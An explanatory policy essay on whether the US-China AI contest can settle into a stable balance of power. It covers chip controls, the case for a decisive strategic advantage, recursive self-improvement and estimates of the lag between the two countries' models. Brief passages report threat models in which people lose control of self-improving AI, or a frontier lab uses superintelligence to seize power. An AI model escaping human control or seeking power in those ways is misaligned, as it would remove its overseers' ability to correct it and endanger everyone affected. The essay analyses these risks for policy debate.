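# The US-China AI contest: can a balance of power hold without agreed rules?

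## The contest, the terms and the main positions

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI), and both governments treat it as a source of economic and military power. Their contest may end with one country far enough ahead to dictate terms to the other, or it may settle into a balance in which both keep competing and neither can dictate terms. Officials and researchers disagree about which outcome is more likely and whether a balance could last without agreed rules. In this debate, rules are binding limits on the development or use of AI that one government sets at home or two governments agree on, so talks and hotlines alone do not count.

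### How the rivalry arose

China's State Council declared AI a national priority in July 2017 in its *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*, calling it a new focus of international competition. China was to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, lead the world in some AI technologies by 2025, and become "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. The council acknowledged that China lacked high-end chips and major original results in basic theory and core algorithms, and had far too few top specialists.

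The shortage of chips gave Washington leverage. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. US officials have revised the controls repeatedly since, most recently in November 2026. The controls targeted compute, which means the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI, and also the number of operations performed.

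Many Americans assumed that their lead was comfortable until January 2025, when the Chinese startup DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run). A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI described R1 as a match for recent American reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1. Before then, at least four American companies had seemed to be building frontier models (the most capable models at a given time), and no Chinese company had. Within days Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, was telling colleagues that people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment", according to *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026), an essay that questions whether "race" is the right word. Dario Amodei, who heads the American AI company Anthropic, saw R1 as a reason to restrict Chinese access to chips further. But R1 could also be taken as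 evidence that a country short of chips can still come close.

In July 2025 the Trump administration published its strategy under the title "Winning the Race". The White House, in *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), described a race for "global dominance" and compared it to the space race. Its programme had three parts:

- At home, federal agencies were to find and repeal rules that hinder AI, and to consider limiting AI funding for states with burdensome AI laws.
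- The government was to speed up permits for data centres, chip factories and power supply.
- Abroad, the United States was to sell its chips, models and standards to allies as a package while denying advanced compute to adversaries. The means included location checks on chips and new controls on the component sub-systems of chipmaking machines.

None of the seven headings in the section on diplomacy concerns an agreement with China. One is about countering Chinese influence in international bodies, where the White House saw too many "burdensome regulations".

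The plan is less focused on racing than its title suggests. The White House wrote that the bottleneck was often the slow spread of AI through the economy and the armed forces, not a shortage of good models. It also wanted government testing of frontier models for national security risks, and research into how to understand and control AI systems. Its idea of victory is fairly modest. It expected whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" to set global standards and reap economic and military benefits, which is some way short of being able to give China orders.

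Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in person in 2026. They met in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November, and a fourth meeting is due in Miami in mid-December. In Washington, they agreed to set up a channel on AI safety. After Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that both leaders wanted humans involved in any major military action, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

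According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, the White House said in September that the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Researchers use superintelligence much more narrowly, for AI that is far better than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. American statements from this period may therefore use the term to mean AI in general, as Bessent does when he speaks of "SI" in military decisions.

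### Balance, advantage and stability

A balance of power is a distribution of strength in which no state can dominate the others. The phrase also refers to the process that produces it, in which states arm themselves or join forces against the strongest. Before 1914, for example, Britain settled old colonial quarrels with France and Russia, largely because German power was growing.

A balance of power ends if one side gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals. Such a lead is very hard to achieve. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and still could not push the Soviet Union out of Eastern Europe. *Promethean Rivalry* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), notes that this nuclear advantage was short-lived and that a decades-long stalemate followed. To give a country a decisive advantage, AI might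 have to let it find and disable all of a rival's nuclear forces before they could be launched. People who take the possibility seriously usually point to recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the research that produces its successors. A lead of a few months might then grow instead of closing.

Strategic stability is a condition in which neither rival gains by striking first in a crisis or feels forced into an arms build-up. Striking first can bring an advantage if, for example, two countries keep their nuclear missiles in silos whose locations both know, and each missile carries several warheads. One missile can then destroy several of the other side's, so each country has a reason to fire first in a crisis. Moving the missiles to submarines, which are hard to find, removes that reason.

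Arms-race stability concerns the years between crises. If one country builds a shield against missiles, the other has a reason to build more missiles to get through it. Both end up with more weapons even though neither intends to attack. One form of stability does not guarantee the other. Two countries with well-hidden submarines may have little to gain from a first strike and still spend heavily to outbuild each other. AI could disturb both forms, because a government that expects its rival to pull decisively ahead next year has a motive to sabotage the rival's data centres now and to spend heavily on its own.

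Diplomats have given the same phrase another meaning. In May 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". Zongyuan Zoe Liu's *China and the U.S. Agreed to 'Strategic Stability' in Beijing* compares the two governments' accounts and finds that they meant different things by it. In Washington the term often implies reducing risk between rivals. Chinese officials also include respect for China's "core interests", Taiwan above all, and want the United States to stop defining the relationship mainly as competition. Arms Control Today's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* likewise treats the phrase as referring to politics and economics as much as to the military balance. The communiqués are therefore poor evidence that stability in the older, military sense exists.

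A security dilemma arises when steps one state takes for its own safety make its rival less safe. Chip controls are a fair example. American officials defend them as a way to keep military capability from an adversary. A Chinese planner sees a foreign government controlling the supply of a vital input, and has every reason to build a domestic supply. Bessent said in November that Chinese buyers had placed few orders for the H200, the best Nvidia chip they can buy under licence, because they were trying to build their own chip industry, though he thought they were probably many years behind. If they succeed, Washington loses the leverage it gets from the controls. The concept of a security dilemma assumes, however, that both sides mainly want to be safe. When a government announces that it seeks dominance, its rival's fear is well founded, and reassurance will not remove it.

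### Power between states and the safety of the technology

Much writing on the contest conflates the question of whether power between the two states stays balanced with the question of whether AI stays safe, whoever has it. Safe here means that people keep control of the technology and that criminals or terrorists cannot use it to cause mass harm.

Keeping power balanced and keeping AI under control are separate problems. Two evenly matched countries could each lose control of an AI system, and the balance between them would not help. CNAS cites the precedent of NotPetya, a 2017 Russian cyberattack that spread out of control and eventually hit Russia as well. Conversely, AI that obeyed every order could give one government a decisive advantage.

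Officials sometimes treat rules for AI as separate from the competition over it. Bessent said that the understanding on human involvement in military decisions had "nothing to do with competition", and in the same interview urged American labs to keep their lead. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi asked for coordination to ensure that AI always remains under human control, a request that does not address the distribution of power.

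Still, the questions affect each other, because a developer that fears losing may skip precautions. CNAS therefore concludes that near-equality is dangerous. If an uncooperative China were close behind, it argues, standards would probably fall on both sides, so the United States should get as far ahead as it can. Others share this worry about haste but conclude that the two countries should slow down together.

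### Four positions

The White House holds that one side can win the contest and that America should try. CNAS argues this more fully. It expects AI to shape warfare, state power, genetics and catastrophic risk, and sees little chance of real cooperation with Beijing on any of them. It also holds that the race is already under way and that there is no better alternative, and concludes that the United States must pursue "decisive technical superiority". Anthropic, an AI company, makes a similar case, arguing that democracies must lead, that they already hold a substantial lead in compute, and that their main task is to avoid squandering it.

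The weak point is that the meaning of "lead" is unclear. In the blog essay *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks which capabilities the United States would lead in, by how much and for how long, and how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage. Bauschard also asks why we should assume the United States would still control AI if it became powerful enough to outweigh manufacturing, energy and alliances, a question that seems hard to escape.

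Almost nobody defends in full the view that no one will win and that the balance will hold by itself, so it has to be put together from separate arguments. Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, expects "asymmetric bipolarity", in which two leading powers are each ahead in different parts of AI and neither is ahead overall. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as pursuing other kinds of progress, partly because of constraints on their industry and partly because of Beijing's priorities. If the two countries are running different races, there may be no overall winner, but that does not show that the result would be peaceful.

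Others claim that rules do harm. Vice President JD Vance warned in Paris in February 2025 that onerous regulation would mean "paralyzing" a promising technology. At the Shenzhen summit, Trump opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). But Vance and Trump want to win the contest rather than maintain a stable balance of power.

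A more guarded view is that a balance can hold without a treaty, as long as governments work at it. The best-known proposal is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang put forward in 2025. Under MAIM, each power deters a rival's bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it. Other writers put resilience first and would strengthen computer networks, public health and military command so that a rival's lead, or an accident, does less damage.

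Finally, some argue that the balance needs negotiated limits. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that Washington and Beijing lead a group of states in limiting the size of AI training runs and restricting dangerous research, while keeping today's safe applications available. They expect little trust between the parties, so their plan relies on verification, or checking that each party keeps the agreement. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, asked for much less in 2026. It wanted the two governments to share their fears about losing control of AI and begin discussing how to moderate the pace of its development, with no expectation of a treaty.

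Many authors combine parts of these positions. Amodei fears both a Chinese lead and AI escaping human control. Bauschard considers this a contradiction, but a person can want both a lead and a slower race, even though each aim makes the other harder to reach. CNAS emphasizes superiority but also recommends more diplomacy on AI in nuclear command and control. The Chinese government has wanted since 2017 both to lead the world in AI and to keep it "controllable".

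### Why the evidence is indirect

No rivalry over advanced AI has yet ended, so there is no precedent for how such contests end. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal attributes the difficulty of predicting the outcome to the technology. Many leaders of the frontier labs expect performance to keep rising predictably with more data and computing power, which could bring superintelligence within three to five years and transform geopolitics. Other researchers doubt this. The people best placed to judge mostly work inside those labs, and governments and outside scholars see only part of what they know.

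Three kinds of evidence bear on this question, and each is limited. Analysts can measure how many months apart American and Chinese models are, but that measurement doesn't show how much the gap would matter in a war or a trade dispute. Game theorists can work out when rivals will cut corners, but only by assuming how much each side gains from winning, which is disputed. Some arms control treaties have held and others have failed. Their lessons come largely from warships and warheads, which inspectors can count, whereas a trained model is a file that anyone with access can copy.

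War games, forecasts and surveys deal with AI directly, but they show how people or AI models behave in imagined situations, or what experts expect. The diplomatic record covers real events, but it is very short, and the two governments describe the same meetings differently. Before any verified limits on AI training took effect, engineers could test parts of the scheme, but no test could settle how either government would behave under it during a serious crisis.

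## Would a lead in AI decide the contest?

A lead in AI decides the contest only if it becomes a decisive strategic advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who coined the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, defined it as an advantage large enough for "complete world domination". According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the idea became popular in American policy circles after ChatGPT's release, along with the beliefs that human-level AI was imminent and would arrive suddenly.

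Anyone who holds all three beliefs has a strong reason to restrict chip sales to China. Dan Wang's *2025 letter*, an annual essay by a writer on Chinese technology, explains that the controls push Chinese companies to replace American technology. That barely matters if the contest will be over in a few years, but it makes the controls look much worse if the contest lasts for decades.

### The case for a decisive winner

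The argument has four steps:

1. One country's developers get ahead, perhaps by only a few months.
2. Their models become good enough to do AI research, so the next models arrive sooner and do the research better still.
3. The rival's models cannot yet do this, and the gap widens.
4. The leader turns its AI to weapons, cyberattacks or industry and gains something the rival cannot counter, such as a way to cripple its military command.

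In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reject the race but reconstruct the reasoning behind the last step. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI at least as good as the most competent humans in every cognitive field. In this argument, AGI could automate most or all labour, and large groups of AI systems working together could then speed up science and the economy. A country with a massive economic and technological lead would soon have a military lead too.

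In January 2025, about a week after DeepSeek released R1, Amodei applied the argument to the two countries in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He expected that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would require millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. He thought American companies would certainly have the chips, but whether Chinese companies would have them depended on export controls, so the controls would decide which of two worlds followed.

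If China could not get the chips, only the United States and its allies would have such models, and the world would be unipolar, at least for a time. These countries might turn their temporary lead into a lasting one, since AI can eventually help build smarter AI. If China did get the chips, the world would be bipolar, but Amodei did not expect it to stay balanced. Even with equally good AI, China could probably direct more talent and money to military uses, and its large industrial base could help it take a commanding lead "not just for AI but for everything".

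Amodei expected no lasting balance in the bipolar world and hoped for a lasting American lead in the unipolar one. In his argument, better models decide the contest in the unipolar world, while factories and state direction decide it in the bipolar world, where the models are equal. The bipolar argument gives considerable support to the view that models alone do not win. Amodei called a lasting American lead "at least the possibility", which is more tentative than the essay's policy advice might suggest, but a possibility can still justify strict controls if the stakes are high enough.

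Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, separates several claims that advocates of racing tend to treat as one. The first is that AI that gives a superpower a decisive advantage may be possible in principle. A stronger claim is that the United States can build it soon enough to justify the investment. A still stronger one is that trying to build it is America's best option once China reacts, whether by starting its own programme, obstructing the American one or, at the extreme, attacking first. Someone can accept the first claim and reject the others.

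### Would a small lead grow?

If AI progress speeds up, a fixed lead in time becomes a larger lead in capability. Suppose that Chinese models follow the same path as American ones, always three months behind. If capability doubles every year, the Chinese models are about 84% as capable as the American ones. If self-improvement makes capability double every month, the same three-month delay leaves them one-eighth as capable.

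Self-improvement could therefore turn a three-month lead into a very large gap in capability, but only while progress is rapid. Once progress slows, three months is a small difference again. To gain a permanent advantage, the leader has to act while the gap is large or use that time to stop the rival from following. Wang makes a similar point about superintelligence. Chinese labs would probably be close behind, so the United States may lose its monopoly, as it did with the atomic bomb, unless its advantage is decisive immediately.

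Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a country one level ahead in AI capability might have better AI but no decisive advantage. They say advocates of racing seem to imagine a level at which AI beats everything below it, including AI just one level down. They find it at least as plausible that a country would need to be at level 30 while its rival was at level 15 for a decisive advantage.

Whether the steep stretch has begun is partly an empirical question, and some of the most useful evidence comes from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development, although AI was automating some components of the work while humans remained involved. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*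 (2026), AI writes more than 75% of the laboratory's production code, and the share of code changes with heavy AI involvement rose from about 44% in April to 91% in September. Yet about 88% of code changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from people.

Then, in an interview published on 29 November, the head of the laboratory, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains and faster launches. Google had released four Gemini 4 models in about five weeks. According to *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026), the AI helps researchers design models, tune their settings, generate training data and find bugs. Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process runs on its own.

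The October finding and the November interview are compatible. AI can do a large share of the work without raising the overall pace if each improvement is harder to find than the last, or if researchers spend most of their time waiting for chips to run experiments. A company can also launch models more often without making discoveries faster. Google has some reason to play down acceleration in a safety report, and some reason to play it up in an interview during a year when its parent plans to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure.

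AI is already helping to build its successors, but at Google DeepMind people still steer most of the work. TNW, a technology news site, similarly describes the step from models that help with code to fully autonomous self-improvement as a large one. Other laboratories may be further along than Google DeepMind.

Self-improvement widens the American lead only if American AI speeds up American research by more than Chinese AI speeds up Chinese research. Google's figures cover only the American side, so we can't tell from them whether this is happening. Chinese models are good enough to be useful for programming. Graylin notes in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that the American company Cursor built a coding model by fine-tuning Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model.

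Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, doubt that self-improvement would produce a lasting lead. The two law professors argue that diminishing returns are normal in technology, and that AI's performance rises only with the logarithm of training resources, so each further gain of the same size requires multiplying those resources again. They expect hardware, industrial capacity and electricity to become the real limits, and competitors to catch up once their own systems start to improve themselves.

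The point about logarithms is weaker than it looks, because it describes how much more computing power helps with a given set of techniques, and self-improving AI would find better ones. Amodei guessed in January 2025 that better techniques and hardware were already shifting the cost curve about fourfold a year. The limits on hardware and electricity are harder to dismiss, because even a very capable AI needs power stations, which take time to build. China is well placed to supply electricity. By Wang's figures, its generating capacity grew from a third of America's in 2000 to more than two and a half times America's in 2024.

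### How knowledge leaks

A lead also shrinks when the follower learns from the leader. Arbel and Tokson argue that this happens so readily in AI that a leader who moves faster may speed up its competitors too. In 2017 Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, and said little about its methods. But o1 showed everyone that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had its own reasoning model, R1, ready four months later.

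A more direct form of copying is distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. Anthropic has reported what it calls industrial-scale distillation campaigns by DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, with more than 16 million exchanges through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Stealing a model outright would be quicker. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level cybersecurity scale on which only the top level protects a developer against a well-resourced state's most determined operations. Observers generally put AI companies at level two or three, and the companies could not reach the top level in a few months. A thief would still need the skill and the chips to run and improve the model.

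Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that leads in some technologies have lasted for decades, such as stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process for printing the most advanced chips. Those leads rest on factories, enormous investment and know-how that nobody has fully written down, whereas AI advances spread through papers, public access to models and researchers who change jobs.

This contrast may be less secure than Arbel and Tokson suggest. Most of their examples depend on a company publishing a paper or selling access to a model. If a laboratory kept its best system to itself, competitors couldn't distill it and would get fewer hints about how it worked. They would have to rely mainly on espionage and poaching staff. Companies have a reason to avoid that much secrecy, because they would lose revenue and users, but a government that believed it was close to a decisive advantage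 might insist on it.

### From better models to power over a rival

Even if the lead does grow, the leader still has to turn better models into military or economic power before its rival catches up. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argued in November 2026 that human and organizational change, more than the capability of models, will set the pace of AI's effects, even though they expect the technology to keep improving quickly.

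Graylin, who has spent 35 years helping American companies build technology businesses in China, writes that the US military can take more than 12 months to certify a model for classified work. Recent reports suggest that American planners prepared operations against Iran with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model then 20 months old. Graylin thinks Chinese agencies face far fewer delays. If so, an American lead of a few months could disappear before the US military was allowed to use the models behind it.

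These are peacetime procedures, and a government that thought it had a war-winning system would probably ignore them. Graylin accepts this but points out that it would mean using an untested system in an all-out surprise attack on China, with devastating retaliation to follow. Defenders of the decisive-advantage argument could also reply that superintelligence would speed up adoption by writing the software, running the tests and training the staff. That may be right for software, but weapons still need factories. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite work by Ding and Dafoe, who studied how previous general-purpose technologies spread and thought it unlikely that a country could quickly turn AI into military dominance. On this view, strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones, and slow progress in robotics limits how fast AI can produce them.

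Cyberattacks are the most plausible exception, since a country can use a new hacking tool without building anything. But leads in hacking also seem to be short. In spring 2026, many people took Anthropic's Mythos model, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, as evidence that the United States was winning. Graylin notes that unauthorized people reportedly soon had access to it, and that GPT 5.5, a publicly available model, matched it on new benchmarks.

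Nuclear weapons are the largest obstacle to domination. Arbel and Tokson observe that many of China's nuclear systems are not networked and would be hard to disrupt with cyberattacks or AI-directed weapons. This is a good reason to doubt that hacking alone could disarm China, but it answers the broader worry about AI less fully, because keeping a launcher off the network does not hide it from satellites.

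Mateusz adds that being much more powerful than an opponent is often not enough to get what you want. The United States failed to get the governments it wanted in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, despite being far stronger. However, these cases mostly show how hard it is to run another country. American forces defeated Iraq's army in a few weeks in 2003, but the occupation went badly. A state that wanted only to disarm its rival, and did not much care what happened there next, would need less power than one that wanted to spread its values without causing morally unacceptable harm.

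How much a lead matters also depends on what its holder is willing to do, as Sam Roggeveen argues in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*. Getting the atomic bomb first mattered enormously in the Second World War because the countries were already fighting for survival, but it is less clear that coming second, third or fourth made much difference in the Cold War. Arbel and Tokson argue that the only lasting way to win a military AI race is to use the lead to conquer the competitor, destroy its ability to do AI research or threaten it with annihilation. Politicians who promise to win have not told voters that they mean this, and they may not mean it.

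A decisive advantage also requires some government or group to stay in control of the AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that the faster AI improves itself, the greater the risk that people lose control of it, in which case no country has the advantage. Rapid progress would therefore make a small lead large, but also make it less likely that anyone could use that lead.

They present their objections as inconclusive and lower the expected benefit of racing only modestly, which seems about right. All four steps in the winner's argument have to hold. If each had a 60% chance given the ones before it (a figure chosen only for illustration), the chance of all four holding would be about 13%. Some advocates of racing are far more confident than that, but a 13% chance of one country dominating the world would still be one of the most important facts in politics.

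### Several contests instead of one

Colin Kahl starts from the present contest and doubts that it has a single prize. In July 2025 Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, counted five races:

- **Innovation:** The United States had a narrow and fragile lead in the sprint towards AGI, with the best Chinese models only months behind.
- **National security:** American agencies struggled to get the latest models and to change how they worked. China had an advantage in turning commercial technology into military capability.
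- **The economy:** American companies excelled in software, while China led the world in installing industrial robots and had begun to run factories without human workers.
- **The world's AI infrastructure:** American investors favoured rich partner countries, and China offered subsidized, "good enough" systems to many of the others.
- **Safety:** Each side was tempted to cut corners, in a race to the bottom that both should avoid.

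In *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), Kahl argued that an edge in one part of AI does not automatically carry over to another. A country can have the best language models without having the most robots, or dominate chips and data centres while other countries adopt its rival's standards. Kahl thought Donald Trump's decision in December 2025 to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China made a divided outcome more likely, in which American firms would keep their lead in advanced AI services while Chinese firms would spread slightly less advanced but cheaper technology around the world and build AI into machines and factories. Kahl considers this asymmetric bipolarity the most plausible result.

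Like Amodei, Wang thinks Chinese industry could turn AI into military strength, but Wang does not believe that superintelligence would decide the contest. American companies have built data centres superbly, but Wang thinks they have planned poorly for the power supply and for getting the rest of society to use AI. Chinese companies have been more interested in putting AI into robots and production lines. Americans may end up using AI to produce more presentations and lawsuits, while China could use it to produce more electronics, drones and munitions.

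Even members of the Trump administration have defined victory modestly. Kahl and Mitre quote David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, as saying that if 80% of the world used American AI technology, "that's winning". This definition is about market share, and the United States could reach 80% while China still refused every American demand. Arbel and Tokson doubt that market leadership would last, since users can switch between models fairly easily and few AI products become more valuable as more people use them.

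Kahl's argument is persuasive about today's AI, but weaker about the kind that most worries people who believe in a decisive advantage: AI that could design better robots, chips and factories. Such AI would help its owner in every part of the contest at once, so a lead in models might carry over to the other areas. Much of the disagreement between Kahl and Amodei is therefore about how capable AI will become, and how quickly. If superintelligence arrives gradually, as the strategist Michael Mazarr expects, each country's strengths in other areas will have time to matter.

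Hardly any of the people who reject the idea that either country can gain a decisive advantage conclude that the two can be left to balance each other without agreed rules. Arbel and Tokson want safety standards, a measured pace of development and international agreements on military AI, and they think the idea of a race gets in the way of all three. Graylin wants channels on AI safety between the two governments and sensible regulation of American laboratories. Wang's advice is closer to a balance without rules, since it concerns power stations, manufacturing and adoption, but Wang wants the United States to come out ahead.

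Kahl probably offers the strongest support for such a balance, though reluctantly. He wants Washington to engage Beijing on the risks they share, and he and Mitre suggested starting by exchanging information about AI incidents and good safety practice. Such exchanges are not binding, so the world he describes, with two unequal leaders, could exist without negotiated limits on AI, provided the governments kept talking. He does not argue that it would be stable if they stopped.

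Doubt that a lead in AI would be decisive may make an agreement easier to reach. A government that expects a long contest without a winner gives up much less by accepting limits than one that expects to win everything, and it may gain by avoiding accidents and wasted spending. But it also has less reason to fear its rival's progress, and so less reason to negotiate.

### What a balance between two states leaves uncovered

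A balance of power restrains governments because each can hurt the other, but criminals and terrorists have much less to lose. Graylin considers misuse by them a bigger and more certain threat than one country gaining a decisive advantage, since governments still fear reprisals and escalation.

Events in autumn 2026 gave this argument some support. In November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported that cyberattacks by people using AI agents had risen markedly since September. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October. The British agency considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than earlier ones, but not novel, and said that good security practice would have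 prevented nearly all of those it had seen. Better defences at home would therefore help a lot, whatever Washington and Beijing agree.

The leaks that make a decisive winner less likely also make this problem worse. If knowledge spreads easily enough to keep China close to the United States, some of it will reach other people too. Arbel and Tokson compare the spread of dangerous AI capabilities to the spread of nuclear technology to Pakistan and North Korea, but a downloadable model is far easier to move than a centrifuge. An asymmetric contest in which Chinese companies win users by giving away capable models would make more of these models available.

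Frontier AI companies also complicate a balance of power between states. Segal warns that a laboratory with superintelligence could use cyberattacks, political influence or new weapons of its own design to seize power. Segal thinks Beijing firmly controls its technology firms, whereas the United States has not yet settled whether the firms or the state should govern AI. China could deter the American government and still have no protection against an American company that Washington did not control.

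## How large the American lead is

The best American models are roughly four to eight months ahead of the best Chinese ones. The American lead in computing power is much larger, while China is ahead in industrial robots and electricity supply. The model figures get the most attention and are the easiest to misread, because a small change in method can shift the estimate by several months.

### How to read a lag off an index

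Epoch AI, a research group, finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14. To measure the gap in months, an evaluator scores many models on the same scale and finds when an American model first reached the best Chinese model's current score. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* provides such a scale by combining many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, scores 130 on the index, and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

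The Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking on 6 November 2025. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time, and Epoch scored it 145. OpenAI's o3 had passed that score in April, so the lag was just under seven months.

Dividing the gap in scores by the rate of progress gives a different estimate from the same data. The best American model in early November, GPT-5 Pro, scored a little over 150, which was 5.3 points ahead of the best Chinese model. Epoch AI calculates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so that gap was equivalent to about four and a half months. Twelve days later Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 154, and the same method then gave a lead of nearly eight months, although the best Chinese score had not changed.

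Companies release models only every few weeks or months, as the blogger scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, so matching a Chinese model to the nearest American one above or below it will get the gap somewhat wrong. The blogger prefers to fit a smooth line through each country's scores and measure the distance between the lines. That seems sensible for describing a trend, but it hides sudden jumps, which are what a government fears most.

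The scores are also uncertain. Epoch's confidence interval for Kimi K2 Thinking runs from 142.8 to 147.0, which is about three and a half months of progress at the usual rate. If the measured lag is seven months, the true lag could easily be five or nine, and a change of a month or two between releases means very little.

For 2026, Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged closed ones, whose developers keep the parameters private, by four months on average, or 8 points. Eight points would normally represent about seven months of progress, so the frontier had probably been advancing unusually fast. The strongest open models are now Chinese, but the gap between open and closed models is still only a rough guide to China's position.

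### What government testers found

CAISI runs its own tests and combines the results using item response theory, a method from exam design. The method treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as an exam question with a difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ)), so a model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI then estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results.

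CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro using 35 models and 16 benchmarks, with equal weight for hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. On its ability scale, 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, each give or take 28, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time. DeepSeek's model was about level with GPT-5, which put it eight months behind.

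DeepSeek's own results suggested a lag of only two months. The difference comes mostly from the choice of tests. On a public benchmark of software repairs, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 74% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On PortBench, a non-public test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Both models got nearly everything right on the mathematics tests, which therefore hardly separated them.

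CAISI's figure is probably the better one. CAISI is an American agency, and outsiders can't check its non-public tests, but it committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results. It also reproduced DeepSeek's reported score on a public science test, so it is less likely to have run the model badly.

Two months later the gap looked smaller. Z.ai, another Beijing company, released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found it similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months old. In hacking it matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months old. But it scored 42% on PortBench, no better than DeepSeek V4 Pro.

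Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tracks AI models' hacking ability. In July 2026 it put leading open-weight models four to seven months behind closed ones, down from six to ten months through most of 2025, according to the newsletter *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026). In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the gap had "broadly held". Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot released in October, did about as well on three new simulated networks as an Anthropic model from June.

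| Period | Chinese models | Estimated lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2025 | Average of leading models | 7 months (range 4 to 14) | Epoch AI |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months | CAISI |
| June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months overall, 4 in hacking | CAISI |
| October 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 4 months, hacking only | UK AISI |

### Why public scores can mislead

Newspapers often report the gap as a percentage. Stanford University's AI Index put it at 2.7% in April 2026, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). In June, the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence put it at a record low of 6%, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (China Daily,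 2026), an article in a Chinese state newspaper, put it at around 3%.

If these figures formed one series, the gap would have more than doubled in the spring and then halved. But a percentage gap depends on the test and is a poor measure of the lead in time. DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by three percentage points on one mathematics test and by 34 on PortBench.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 drew a stronger reaction in July 2026. It beat the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models at front-end coding (building the visible part of websites and apps). Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) treated this as the end of a lead that estimates had put at six to 12 months. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, also concluded that China had caught up, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

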